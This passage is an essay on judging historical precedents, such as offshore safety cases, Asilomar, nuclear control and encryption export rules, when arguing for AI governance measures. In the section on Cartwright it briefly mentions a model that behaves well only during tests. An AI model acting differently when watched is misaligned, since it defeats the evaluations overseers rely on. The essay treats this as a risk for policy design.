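The obvious objection to this counting is that the choice of reference class determines the answer. An advocate of safety cases could limit the class to offshore oil and point to decades with few serious accidents in Britain. A critic could choose British transport and defence since 1994, where people died in accidents that adequate safety cases should have helped to prevent. A third writer might argue that only software belongs in the class because AI is software. That would exclude nearly all the deaths and most of the data.

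The records don't show which reference class is right. *The Outside View's Domain* parodies this problem in a dialogue where Plato argues that death must give rise to life, since sleeping gives rise to waking. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of ignoring research showing that the outside view predicts better. Sleep and death merely look alike, which is not enough to support a prediction about one from the other. Past software projects can help predict how late a new one will finish because they share features that affect delays.

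A writer can't answer the objection by claiming that the class is neutral, but can show how much the result depends on it by choosing several plausible classes before counting, reporting the result for each, and explaining any case left out. For safety cases, three reasonable classes would be offshore oil in any country, all hazardous industries in Britain, and all uses of safety cases for software. The extra work needn't be prohibitive. McKinsey Quarterly describes how Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer, assembled a class of 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns in little more than 36 hours to inform American strategy in Iraq.

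If the three classes gave different answers, the writer would have to argue about which one AI most resembles, and readers could disagree. But sometimes the choice hardly matters. Based on the six attempts listed above, the claim that governments readily adopt safety cases after disasters holds under most ways of defining the class. None of the classes establishes that safety cases have measurably reduced deaths, so an advocate who wants to make that claim needs new evidence rather than a better reference class.

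## Comparing several precedents instead of relying on one

Counting outcomes across a reference class can show how often success followed a remedy, but not what caused the success. A single precedent can't show that either, because several changes happened together. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, for example, any of several reforms could explain a fall in accidents.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement at a workshop on AI policy, where some participants said that regulation had killed innovation in the railways and others blamed unionisation. If the railways had both, describing them in more detail could not settle the disagreement. The participants needed to compare them with an industry that had strict regulation and weak unions, or weak regulation and strong unions.

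### How contrasting cases help

A second precedent helps most if it resembles the first but turned out differently. A feature both cases share can't by itself explain why only one succeeded, so the explanation must involve a difference between them.

Genetic engineering provides such a pair. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes two attempts by scientists to pause their own field. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, fearing that altered microbes might cause cancer. Laboratories everywhere complied. The following year, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that research could resume under restrictions. Four decades later, after the invention of CRISPR-Cas9, a precise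 gene-editing tool, scientists called for a pause on editing human embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Eminent scientists publicly asked for a pause on both recombinant DNA research and embryo editing, so the request alone can't explain why the first pause held. Vermeer points out that recombinant DNA researchers were a small community who kept to technical questions about safety, whereas embryo editing raised ethical questions, involved more groups and attracted more commercial interest. He adds the case of human reproductive cloning, where disagreement about ethics also prevented effective international rules. That supports the ethical explanation without ruling out the others. One person can break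 a pause, so the number of laboratories able to do the work may matter more than what they disagree about.

A writer looking for AI precedents can use the same procedure. The writer first chooses cases with different outcomes, including at least one in which the favoured remedy failed or nobody tried it, then drafts a few questions and answers all of them for every case. Asking different questions about different cases, such as what regulators did well in the successes and what companies did badly in the failures, makes the cases look more different than they were. The answers let the writer compare past cases with one another, whereas Neustadt and May used their lists to compare each past case with the present. Last, the writer reports any case that contradicts the lesson, and any disagreement between historians about what happened.

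### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people already propose them as models for governing AI, and also because they differ. The table lists his answers to four questions, and its last column summarises the outcomes he describes. His answer on the military use of genetic engineering refers to the 1970s.

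| Technology | Security or safety risks | Civilian and military uses | Hard to enter the field | Controllable physical parts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly good: ten states have acquired weapons, fewer than officials feared |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes | Mostly good, though governments gave up some control |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Bad: export controls hurt American companies and weakened security |
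| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | Mixed: one pause held and one failed |

Export controls on encryption are the most instructive failure. For about two decades, the United States classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong ones. Determined users got strong encryption anyway, and American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals. To satisfy the rules, engineers wrote weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in 2023. Vermeer warns that governments may have similar trouble controlling AI software and model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

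Of Vermeer's two main explanations for success, agreement on norms fits the outcomes better than controllable physical parts. Only encryption lacked such parts, but restraint also failed with embryo editing, which needs laboratories and patients. Agreement on norms means shared views about how people should develop and use a technology. For example, the government's oversight of encryption research worked while academics accepted its aims, and broke down as that agreement faded.

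But agreement is hard to measure separately from the outcome. Historians tend to conclude that researchers agreed with a pause if they obeyed it, and that agreement was lacking if someone broke it. Most of the dissent over embryo editing that Vermeer describes dates from 2019, after the babies were born. Evidence of disagreement before 2018 would strengthen his explanation.

His test of failure also suits some cases better than others. He defines a governance failure as a widely regretted outcome caused by a breach of existing controls. The early internet could hardly fail by this definition, because it had few controls to breach. The definition also misses much of the harm from encryption policy, which came from the controls themselves. Asking the same questions of each case includes judging success by the same standard.

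Vermeer's recommendations are conditional, which makes them easier to check than a general appeal to history. He thinks nuclear-style oversight may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If AI poses little risk, the internet may be a better model. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, he suggests governing it more like genetic engineering and advises caution about repeating the export controls on encryption.

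### Two accounts of Asilomar

In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that commentators and policymakers too often rely on one episode, usually Asilomar or the Manhattan Project. They urge policymakers to consider several analogies and disanalogies together, because each brings out different harms and benefits. Their examples are nuclear secrecy, biomedical research and forensic science.

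Vermeer mentions the lawyers, journalists and officials who attended Asilomar, and credits the scientific community with designing rules that let research proceed safely. Aidinoff and Kaiser instead describe a meeting almost entirely of life scientists, which was a small part of a longer process. In June 1976, on the same evening that the federal government announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on the research. A board of local researchers, doctors, officials and residents then met in public twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections, and Cambridge soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

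One precedent can therefore support both leaving the rules to scientists and refusing to do so. More detail about Cambridge won't show which view is right, because the city had both the scientists' guidelines and its own rules, as well as two famous universities that might have attracted companies anyway. Aidinoff and Kaiser name six other places where residents debated local regulations, including Ann Arbor, Madison and San Diego. They don't compare how research fared in those places and in places that only followed the federal guidelines. That comparison would be a better test of whether public scrutiny helped.

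The polygraph, or lie detector, offers a sharper contrast. At a murder trial in 1922 a judge refused to admit polygraph evidence, and the resulting rule required that scientists generally accept a method before courts could use it. Expert reviews in 1983 and 2003 found the evidence for polygraphs weak, and the later one helped keep them out of courtrooms. Employers faced no such rule. The 1983 review, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that more than a million tests a year were given outside the federal government for employment decisions alone. The machine and the science were the same in both settings, so neither can explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a judge could refuse the evidence, while a job applicant could not easily refuse the test.

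### Forty-three works on the nuclear analogy

Nuclear technology is probably the most popular precedent for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, using nuclear terms together with "artificial intelligence", and checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory or made no recommendations for AI.

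These rules are sensible for a review of lessons, but they favour authors who found some. Someone who studied nuclear regulation and concluded that it offered no lessons might make no recommendation and so be left out of the review. The total of 43 measures the analogy's popularity among researchers rather than its reliability.

Hatz sorts the works into four areas:

- the early development and control of a transformative technology
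- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Some authors contrast cases within nuclear history. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, compare the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War for international control of atomic energy, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In their account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The two cases make a good pair because they involve the same technology and main rivals, although much else had changed in two decades.

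Hatz finds the work on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on "proven frameworks". The seven works she cites on this recommend measures such as a single regulator with a clear mandate, limits on acceptable risk, and compulsory insurance. Some favour having private auditors check companies' governance and security under public supervision, while government bodies test the most safety-critical models themselves. A paper by Wasil, Clymer and others recommends "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that certain risks stay below set limits. This is close to a safety case, and Clymer also led one of the two 2024 papers that started the discussion of AI safety cases, so the literatures on domestic regulation and safety cases are not independent.

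Hatz doesn't say what the frameworks have proved. Showing that they work would require comparing accident records under different kinds of nuclear regulation, and Downer's point that reactors are few and varied suggests this would be hard. The choice of cases may also explain some of the optimism. Writers on international control have to deal with the Baruch Plan and the enforcement problems of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whereas writers on domestic safety mostly start from regulators that still exist.

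### What an analogy can do without close similarity

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI is too different from nuclear technology because it is software, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that an analogy is useful in at least three ways that don't require close similarity.

An analogy can supply concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any country from trying to dominate the others. An analogy can also show what not to do, and it can widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, which makes a similar proposal for AI sound less outlandish.

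None of these functions supports the claim that a remedy will work. The concept of deterrence helps people describe a rivalry, but predicting that threats of sabotage will keep the peace requires evidence that AI rivals can see and reach each other's projects. A policy that statesmen once took seriously can still fail, as the Baruch Plan did.

Warnings are more complicated because some rely on differences between the cases and others on similarities. Hatz argues that differences can be instructive, and that an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA may not suit AI because software is harder to monitor than uranium. This is a good reason not to count the IAEA's successes in favour of such a plan. It doesn't show that inspecting AI must fail, since inspectors could track specialised computer chips instead, as several of the works propose. Someone who predicts that China will reject an AI treaty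 that preserves an American lead, because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, needs as much evidence that the cases are alike as someone predicting success. Pessimistic lessons are easy to accept with too little scrutiny because they sound cautious.

Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. Her argument therefore supports much of what AI researchers take from older industries, such as the principle that whoever creates a risk must make the argument for safety, the warning from the Nimrod, and the example of a regulator that can keep an oil platform shut. These would be useful even if safety cases had never saved a life. But her argument does not support the claim that safety cases will make AI safer because they made oil platforms safer.

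### A workshop that used history

The workshop that Lempert and colleagues describe mostly used history to widen participants' imagination. RAND and the Long Run Institute held it in Washington in June 2024 for 12 people, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They used a method called backcasting, which starts from a desirable future, in this case set in 2045, and works backwards to explain how society got there. Two groups spent the morning on different futures. Over lunch they heard three case studies: technologies that displaced workers, electricity and investment bubbles, and monopolies around 1900. They then revised their explanations.

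Lempert and colleagues report that the groups spent the morning criticising the scenarios and sketching familiar policies, and took a broader view after lunch. They tentatively credit the case studies for the change. They admit that they did not formally evaluate the effect of history, and that future workshops need a wider range of people and more detailed scenarios. Most participants already had some connection with the organisers.

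Comparing the morning and afternoon discussions is also problematic because the organisers had sent everyone a 30-page description of the case studies beforehand, so the morning discussion was not free of history. And a group may range more widely in its second session regardless of what it hears at lunch. Lempert and colleagues suggest a much better test, in which only some participants receive historical cases. Their pilot shows that busy people will discuss historical cases for an afternoon, but it does not yet show that this helps them make better policy.

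### California's use of precedents

An official report from California provides a test of these methods. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three academic leaders for advice on governing AI. A draft report appeared in March 2025, and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed in June.

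Bommasani and colleagues examine three cases at length. They conclude from the internet's history that early design choices are hard to undo, so developers should build in safety from the start. They use tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking, to argue for public disclosure. Oil companies accurately modelled global warming while stressing uncertainty in public, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend trusting companies' expertise but having third parties verify their claims. They discuss pesticides, building codes and seat belts more briefly, to argue that an industry can thrive under regulation.

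This selection has strengths. It includes good and bad outcomes, and Bommasani and colleagues point out several ways the precedents differ from AI. They say that AI companies' motives may differ from those of tobacco and oil companies, and that governments can confine rules on buildings or pesticides to a territory more easily than rules on software.

However, they don't ask the same questions of every case. They examine tobacco and oil for a lack of transparency and outside checks, but pesticides, building codes and seat belts mainly for whether regulation and business could coexist. None of these three successes tests third-party auditing. The recommendation for such auditing relies on a judgement that outside assessment could have improved climate policy if it had existed.

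Their own evidence makes that judgement less certain. Independent researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General did so in 1964, yet the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. The oil companies' private findings also agreed with those of academics. In both cases outsiders had good evidence and policy still lagged. Bommasani and colleagues could reply that auditors with access to company files would have exposed the deception sooner. That is plausible, but it supports access to internal evidence, which an outside audit may not include.

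### The charge of "Really Bad History"

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, reviewed the draft for the Internet Governance Project and attacked its internet case under the heading "Really Bad History". He called the case anachronistic because it projected present knowledge onto people who couldn't have had it. Mueller placed the draft's "missed opportunity to secure the internet" at around 1975. By his count, that was six years before the Internet Protocol was defined and 15 years before the network opened to the public.

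Mueller also objected to the draft's account of the Morris worm, a program that spread out of its author's control in 1988 and compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The draft said that researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses "decades earlier", but he pointed out that the internet did not exist two decades earlier. The draft's evidence was a 1976 article on computer crime, which blamed disorganised operating systems, not the internet.

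The final version keeps both phrases. Its summary of more than 60 submissions includes the complaint that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were, but not the charge of anachronism. The revisions instead put more emphasis on building safety into early designs, the idea Mueller had attacked.

Mueller is right about "decades", since the 1976 article appeared only 12 years before the worm. His suggestion that there was nothing to influence in 1975 is less convincing. According to Vermeer, engineers had published the details of the internet's basic protocols in 1974, and the internet's developers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start. But Vermeer also says that the risks to human safety and national security were largely unforeseen, which supports Mueller's main point. A better candidate for a missed opportunity is the period from 1988,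 when the worm exposed the danger, to 1995, when the US government handed its backbone network to private companies. A claim about those years wouldn't depend on hindsight, but it would still have to identify an available fix that would have lasted.

Mueller offers his own contrasting case, an official networking standard called OSI, which governments backed while internet engineers were writing software that worked. OSI failed, and he infers that public control of the internet would have produced clumsy technology and protected the telephone companies. OSI is a useful comparison because it had a similar purpose but a different outcome. But the US government had funded the internet's early development, so the comparison isn't between government control and its absence. The failure of an official standard is also little evidence that a modest security requirement attached to that funding would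 have failed. Mueller's confident account of what telephone companies would have done is as hard to check as the claim that an opportunity was missed.

His criticism weakens the internet case and the lesson about early action, but not the tobacco and oil cases, which the argument for outside auditing depends on. He also welcomes the draft's support for independent research on AI models.

### Asking one pair of questions of six cases

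Another way to test the argument for auditing is to compare several cases, asking which outsiders checked the evidence in each and whether they could refuse to let the activity go ahead.

| Case | Who checked | Could they refuse? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1950s and 1960s | Medical researchers | No | A one-line warning |
| Oil companies and climate | Academic scientists | No | Companies went on stressing uncertainty |
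| Polygraphs in criminal courts | Judges, guided by scientists | Yes | Courts largely excluded them |
| Polygraphs in hiring | Scientists | No | Over a million tests a year |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | A public board and the city council | Yes | Research continued under stricter rules |
| Encryption exports | US government reviewers | Yes | Weaker security, and limited success in stopping determined users |

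In the first five cases, outsiders with the power to refuse had much more effect than outsiders who had only evidence. This suggests that an outside audit of an AI company will achieve little unless the auditor, or someone who reads the audit, can stop a release. Bommasani and colleagues' cases could not show this by themselves, because nobody in their tobacco and oil examples had the power to refuse.

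The encryption case contradicts any simple version of the lesson. Government reviewers had the power to refuse and used it, but they did so for a purpose that companies and academics no longer shared, and on a product that anyone could copy. The failure of the Nimrod's independent adviser is another reason for caution. The six cases were also chosen for convenience rather than through a systematic search, and tobacco and oil companies had political influence that a polygraph salesman lacked. Encryption is probably the closest match of the six if a developer publishes a model's weights, because a reviewer who objects after publication cannot recall the copies.

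## Stating what a precedent supports

After checking and comparing precedents, an author still has to avoid overstating what they support. Changing a single verb can turn a claim that oil companies had to write safety cases into a claim that their platforms became safer.

### Five strengths of conclusion

The table lists five conclusions that a precedent might support, roughly from weakest to strongest.

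| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Why this doesn't establish the next conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists | A statute, a standard or an actual safety case | A law can demand documents that nobody is able to write or assess |
| It can be administered | Records showing that operators submitted safety cases, that regulators assessed them, and what this cost | The procedure can run smoothly while everyone misses the faults |
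| It fails in known ways | Inquiry reports, audits and inspections, preferably covering several failures | A tool with well-understood faults may do no good even without them |
| It improved safety there | A measured outcome, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise | The improvement may have depended on conditions that the new setting lacks |
| It will improve safety here | A reason why it worked there, and evidence that the same causes will operate here | This is already a forecast, and it can be wrong |

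The Ministry of Defence signed off the Nimrod's safety case with many hazards still open, which illustrates how an organisation can administer a tool without knowing its faults. The order is only rough, because an author could have good evidence that accidents fell and still know little about how safety cases go wrong.

Evidence that a tool improved safety is the hardest kind to find, both for safety cases and for other regulatory tools. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of an American report on regulating high-hazard industries, finds that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. It also notes that people use labels such as "performance-based" inconsistently. Many regimes with that label require companies to have a management system but not to achieve any particular safety result.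 An author who cites the success of "performance-based regulation" may therefore be citing evidence about a different tool.

Mixed regimes cause a similar problem, because evidence that one worked supports the combination rather than any part on its own. In a reply to Leveson's criticisms of safety cases, Wilkinson points out that Cullen recommended both goal-setting and prescriptive rules, and that Britain and Australia adopted both.

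### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Even if someone proved that safety cases had made oil platforms safer, that would not show that they would work elsewhere. *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (Cartwright, 2011) explains why. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, was writing about randomised trials in medicine, which provide much stronger evidence than exists for any safety regime.

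In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups should be alike in everything else that affects the outcome. If the treated group does better in an ideal trial, the treatment must have helped at least some of its members. This proves only that the treatment "works somewhere", but a doctor or a government needs to know that it will work for their own patients or citizens.

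Cartwright thinks this prediction requires knowing three more things. The first is that the treatment reliably promotes the outcome across a range of circumstances, which usually requires understanding why it works. The second is that the new setting contains whatever else the treatment needs to work. The third is that nothing there is strong enough to cancel the effect. A magnet reliably attracts metal, for instance, but it won't lift a wooden object or a metal one that is too heavy.

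For safety cases, the general reason might be that people who have to argue that a system is safe notice gaps they would otherwise miss. They would need help from staff who understand the dangers and from a reviewer who can refuse permission. The benefit could be lost if a model behaves well only during tests, or if a company sets the release date before writing the argument.

This analysis helps advocates somewhat. Cartwright says that two settings are rarely closely similar, but that a prediction doesn't require them to be if the treatment works for a reason that holds in both. The Heimlich manoeuvre works on very different people because their airways are built alike. So frontier AI need not resemble an oil platform in most respects if the reason safety cases work applies to both. But advocates have to defend that reason with evidence from AI as well as from oil.

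Cartwright and her co-author Hardie also use the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013), a blog post on their book, quotes his definition of a cause as an "Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition". A lit match can't start a fire without oxygen and something to burn. Together they are enough, though lightning could start a fire too. If safety cases worked offshore, they probably did so in combination with inspectors, new equipment and a frightened industry. A government that copies only the document leaves out the other conditions it probably needs to work.

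### An advocate's sentence and a sceptic's

An advocate might argue that because safety cases made the North Sea safe after Piper Alpha, they will make frontier AI safe.

"Made" claims that safety cases caused an improvement, and "will" claims that they will do so again. The North Sea records support neither verb. With the same evidence, the advocate could write:

> British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, and the regulator has managed to assess them. Leaks and serious injuries fell, but several reforms took effect together, so we don't know how much safety cases contributed. AI developers should try writing them, because arguing that a system is safe can expose dangers that nobody has dealt with. We don't yet know whether this would prevent accidents with AI.

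The recommendation survives, but it now depends on a reason that readers can examine.

A sceptic might write (also invented): "Montara's safety case failed to prevent the worst blowout in Australia's offshore history, so safety cases will not make AI safe."

On 21 August 2009, a well at the Montara field in the Timor Sea blew out, and it leaked oil and gas for just over ten weeks. *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* (Borthwick, 2010) concluded that when the company suspended the well in March 2009, none of the barriers against a blowout met the company's own standards. Workers had never pressure-tested the cement at the bottom, despite serious problems in pumping it, and had fitted only one of two planned caps. In August they removed that cap, and the well blew out 15 hours later.

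Borthwick also blamed the Northern Territory's Department of Resources, whose oversight he called little more than a "tick and flick" exercise. When the company asked to use caps instead of a cement plug, it got preliminary approval in 30 minutes. The manufacturer told the inquiry that the caps were not meant to hold back a blowout.

However, the plans that the department approved were not safety cases. The Department of Resources, Energy and Tourism's *Final Government Response to the Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* (2011) explains that Australia had chosen a safety case regime in 1991, after the Cullen report. A national safety authority assessed the safety cases, but state and territory governments assessed separate plans for drilling and managing wells. The sceptic could fairly reply that a regime meant to prevent major accidents should not have left the well to a separate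 plan assessed by a different government. That is a criticism of how Australia divided responsibility. After the blowout, Australia gave the national authority control over wells too.

Borthwick's evidence also allows a rough comparison, because regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told him that they would probably not have approved the drilling programme, although they said this after the well had blown out. If so, the fault lay less in the type of rules than in who applied them. Borthwick still thought the move to objective-based rules was "appropriate", provided that regulators put more effort into checking.

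The sceptic could write instead:

Australia already required offshore safety cases when the Montara well blew out in 2009. The operator ignored its own standards, and the regulator that approved its well plans, which were separate from the safety case, did little to check. A government that requires safety cases for AI should expect some developers to depart from what they have written, and should pay for inspections. We can't tell from one blowout how many accidents safety cases prevent, or whether they would work for AI.

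Replacing Montara with the Nimrod, whose safety case really did fail, would correct the factual error, but the inference would still be wrong. One failure refutes the claim that safety cases always prevent disasters. It can't show that they make no difference on average, just as one decade without a disaster can't show that they do. A sceptic who says only that the advocate has not proved the point needs no precedent, but one who predicts failure needs the same kinds of evidence as an advocate who predicts success.

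### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use the following page on a paper that argues for a measure or against it.

| Step | What to check | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which of the five conclusions the author draws | "Proven" or "successful" with no outcome, place or date |
| Source | Whether the author read the original document | An inquiry cited only through a later survey |
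| Law | Whether the rule is still in force | A repealed regulation described in the present tense |
| Story | Whether people who disagreed have reasons | Everyone either helps progress along or holds it up |
| Mechanism | How the measure would stop an accident | The author names the measure but describes no steps |
| Comparison | Which differences affect the mechanism | A list of likenesses, or differences that change nothing |
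| Counting | Which cases and years the author includes | Only adopters, or a baseline that starts with the disaster |
| Rival case | Whether a similar case turned out differently | Every example has the same ending |
| Even treatment | Whether good and bad outcomes count equally | Disasters count as misuse, and quiet years as success |
| Revision | What evidence would change the conclusion | No possible result would count against it |
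| Wording | Whether the verb matches the evidence | "Shows" or "will" after evidence that the tool exists |

A reader who knows an inquiry only through a survey can miss part of what it concluded. Sujan and colleagues cite Haddon-Cave for the criticism that poor safety case practice contributed to accidents by encouraging a "tick-box" approach. This is a fair use of his report, but a reader who knows only that sentence would not learn that he wanted to keep safety cases. Other papers may also refer readers to the survey. For the industrial history, Habli and colleagues recommend Haddon-Cave's review and the one by Sujan and colleagues, which itself cites Haddon-Cave.

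A paper that fails one step may still support a weaker conclusion. For example, a paper with a misleading baseline can't show that deaths fell, but it can still show that operators wrote safety cases. The checklist can become a tick-box exercise, so a reviewer should write the page number or the missing case beside each row instead of a tick.

### The applied history debate

Historians and policy advisers have argued for years about whether such a discipline is worth having. In 2016 Harvard professors Graham Allison, a political scientist, and Niall Ferguson, a historian, published the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*. They define applied history as starting from a present choice and searching the past for precedents that might inform it.

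*Why the President Needs a Council of Historians* (Allison and Ferguson, 2016) proposed that the next American president appoint a Council of Historical Advisers, with a chair, two other full-time members and a small staff, modelled on the Council of Economic Advisers. Its applied historians would suggest policies and assess their probable consequences, as well as supply background. The council would therefore have made forecasts, which need the strongest evidence of all.

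The movement has grown since. According to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Network Newsletter* (2026), its network includes more than 600 people at 70 institutions. Those numbers are evidence that applied history exists and that universities can run it. Similar numbers for safety cases would be evidence only that they exist and that institutions can run them. An earlier attempt to improve public decisions by teaching history is less encouraging. After the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, promoted case studies from the history of science to help citizens and officials judge scientists' work. An essay in the magazine Asterisk says that this did not make them better policy-makers, though it offers no measurements either.

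### Is the discipline too slow?

CBS News' *Should Next President Have A Dream Team Of Historians?* (2016) reported doubts that academic historians could keep up with the White House or agree with one another. An adviser who has a day to brief a minister doesn't have time to read both volumes of Cullen.

Neustadt and May had such people in mind. Donato counts nearly a dozen of their "mini-methods", some as simple as drawing a timeline or asking who, what, where, when and why. Allison and Ferguson's best example of someone acting quickly is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. He had studied the Great Depression, and he responded with measures that stretched the Fed's legal powers. The evidence that history helped him comes largely from his own memoir, but it still counts against the idea that historical knowledge must delay action.

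Bernanke, however, had done his reading years earlier. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Ken Rogoff, whom Allison and Ferguson also praise, spent a decade assembling a database of 350 financial crises. The objection therefore still applies when an emergency concerns something that nobody has studied in advance. An adviser in that position can still make a weaker claim, because changing "safety cases work" to "other industries use safety cases" requires no research.

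### May advocates choose their cases?

Lawyers pick the precedents that help their client and aren't expected to argue the other side, because in court an opponent can reply and a judge hears both. A policy advocate has a weaker claim to the same freedom, since a minister may hear only one adviser.

Critics of the council thought presidents would choose historians who agreed with them. Gene Healy of the Cato Institute pointed out that George W. Bush's administration had listened to Bernard Lewis, an eminent scholar of the Middle East who favoured invading Iraq. Ferguson had also supported the war, and Allison had not opposed it. Healy expected presidents to use a council mainly to put an "intellectual veneer" on decisions they had already made. The American Conservative's *The ‘Council of Historical Advisers’ Is a Terrible Idea* added that the last thing the government needed was officials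 whose job was to find analogies.

Training alone doesn't solve this. Morley (2016), in *Do We Really Want Historians as Policy Advisers?*, argues that professional analogies work the same way as amateur ones, by stressing resemblances and explaining away differences. A professional just has more examples to choose from. Selection can do some good because, as Brands says in *A usable past*, people with a present purpose examine history they would otherwise ignore.

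Advocates may reasonably choose which cases to present, but a selected set can't support a claim about how often a measure works. They should also mention any contrary cases they know of. Readers can't tell what an advocate knows, so this objection still largely holds, and the best protection is to have someone from the other side review the paper.

### Does new technology have any true precedent?

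In *History Has No Lessons for You* (2024), Joseph Stieb, a historian at the US Naval War College, makes the general argument that every situation has its own context and that events depend on accidents that won't recur. He adds that a specific lesson is of little use elsewhere, while a lesson general enough to apply elsewhere is usually banal. His main example is counter-insurgency. After violence in Iraq fell following an increase in American troops in 2007, supporters of counter-insurgency recommended similar methods for Afghanistan, despite its rural insurgency and weaker state. Their opponents also distorted history, by attributing the gains in Iraq to bribes alone.

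Reason's *The Executive Branch Doesn't Need a New Ornament* objects that knowing what has happened doesn't make someone an expert on what will happen. Healy's example is again Lewis, who warned in the Wall Street Journal in August 2006 that Iran might attack Israel with nuclear weapons on the 22nd.

These are strong reasons to distrust a prediction that safety cases will make AI safer because they worked offshore. They are weaker objections to modest uses of history, because an analogy can supply a concept or a warning without a close match. A regulator, for example, can be too friendly with a company whatever the company makes. Montara also suggests a way out of Stieb's dilemma. The advice to give one regulator authority over every document that covers the same danger is more specific than "regulators should be careful," which is banal, and more general than the correct way to test cement,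 which is useless to an AI company.

People who say that a technology has no precedent are making a historical claim, and they need to have looked for precedents first. The Belfer Center's *Applied History* presents the discipline as a check on snap judgements that a situation is "unprecedented" and on claims that it is "just like" an earlier one. Stieb himself accepts that history can offer lessons if they are stated in cautious, probabilistic terms.

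Even careful methods require judgement to estimate that probability. Allison's team at Harvard found 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Either Allison or Ferguson compared today's United States and China with the Europe of 1914, listed seven similarities and seven differences, and concluded that war within a decade was "still unlikely". That may be right, since a decade is a short time, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the count or the lists.

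### Does the standard favour inaction?

If a government waited for proof that a safety measure reduces accidents, it might never regulate anything. The National Academies found a lack of systematic research on types of regulation in general, but regulators still have to choose between them. The Academies advise picking a design that suits the problem, the regulator's ability to enforce it and the companies' ability to comply. They also suggest that regulators and industry collect data on near misses, which can show a rule's effects long before there have been enough disasters to measure them.

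The five strengths limit what an author may claim history shows, but they don't forbid acting without historical proof. A government can require safety cases because the possible harm is great and the cost is bearable, while saying openly that the effect is uncertain. The same standard applies to precedents for leaving companies alone, such as the claim that the internet flourished because nobody regulated it.

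Part of the objection remains, because reviewers mostly examine new proposals, and the existing arrangement goes untested unless someone insists on including it. Careful wording is also a political disadvantage. A minister may prefer "proven in the North Sea" to a paragraph about simultaneous reforms, and an honest advocate can lose to a less scrupulous one on either side.

### Matching the effort to the weight

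The work an author puts into a precedent should depend on how much the argument relies on it. A simple test is to delete the precedent and see whether the recommendation still stands. If it does, the precedent is an illustration, and the author need only confirm that the fact is true and choose a verb that doesn't claim too much, which might take half an hour.

If the precedent is one of several reasons, the author should also read the relevant part of the original document and write out a comparison of the cases. May's rule is to list three similarities and three differences. In Allison and Ferguson's account, anyone who can't list that many should consult a historian.

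When a precedent is the main ground for a law, the author should complete every row of the checklist, publish how they searched for cases, and have a critic of the proposal review the result. A precedent used to support a voluntary trial usually needs less checking.

More checking doesn't require a longer document. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six principles Haddon-Cave recommended for safety cases, including that they be succinct, proportionate and "document-lite". A one-page note that identifies the decisive difference between two cases is more useful to a minister than a fifty-page account of both.

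A precedent can also become more important after publication. An author may mention oil platforms in passing, and a committee may later quote that sentence as its main reason for a bill. The author's half-hour of checking was enough for the paper, but the committee's staff now have to do the additional checking that the bill requires.
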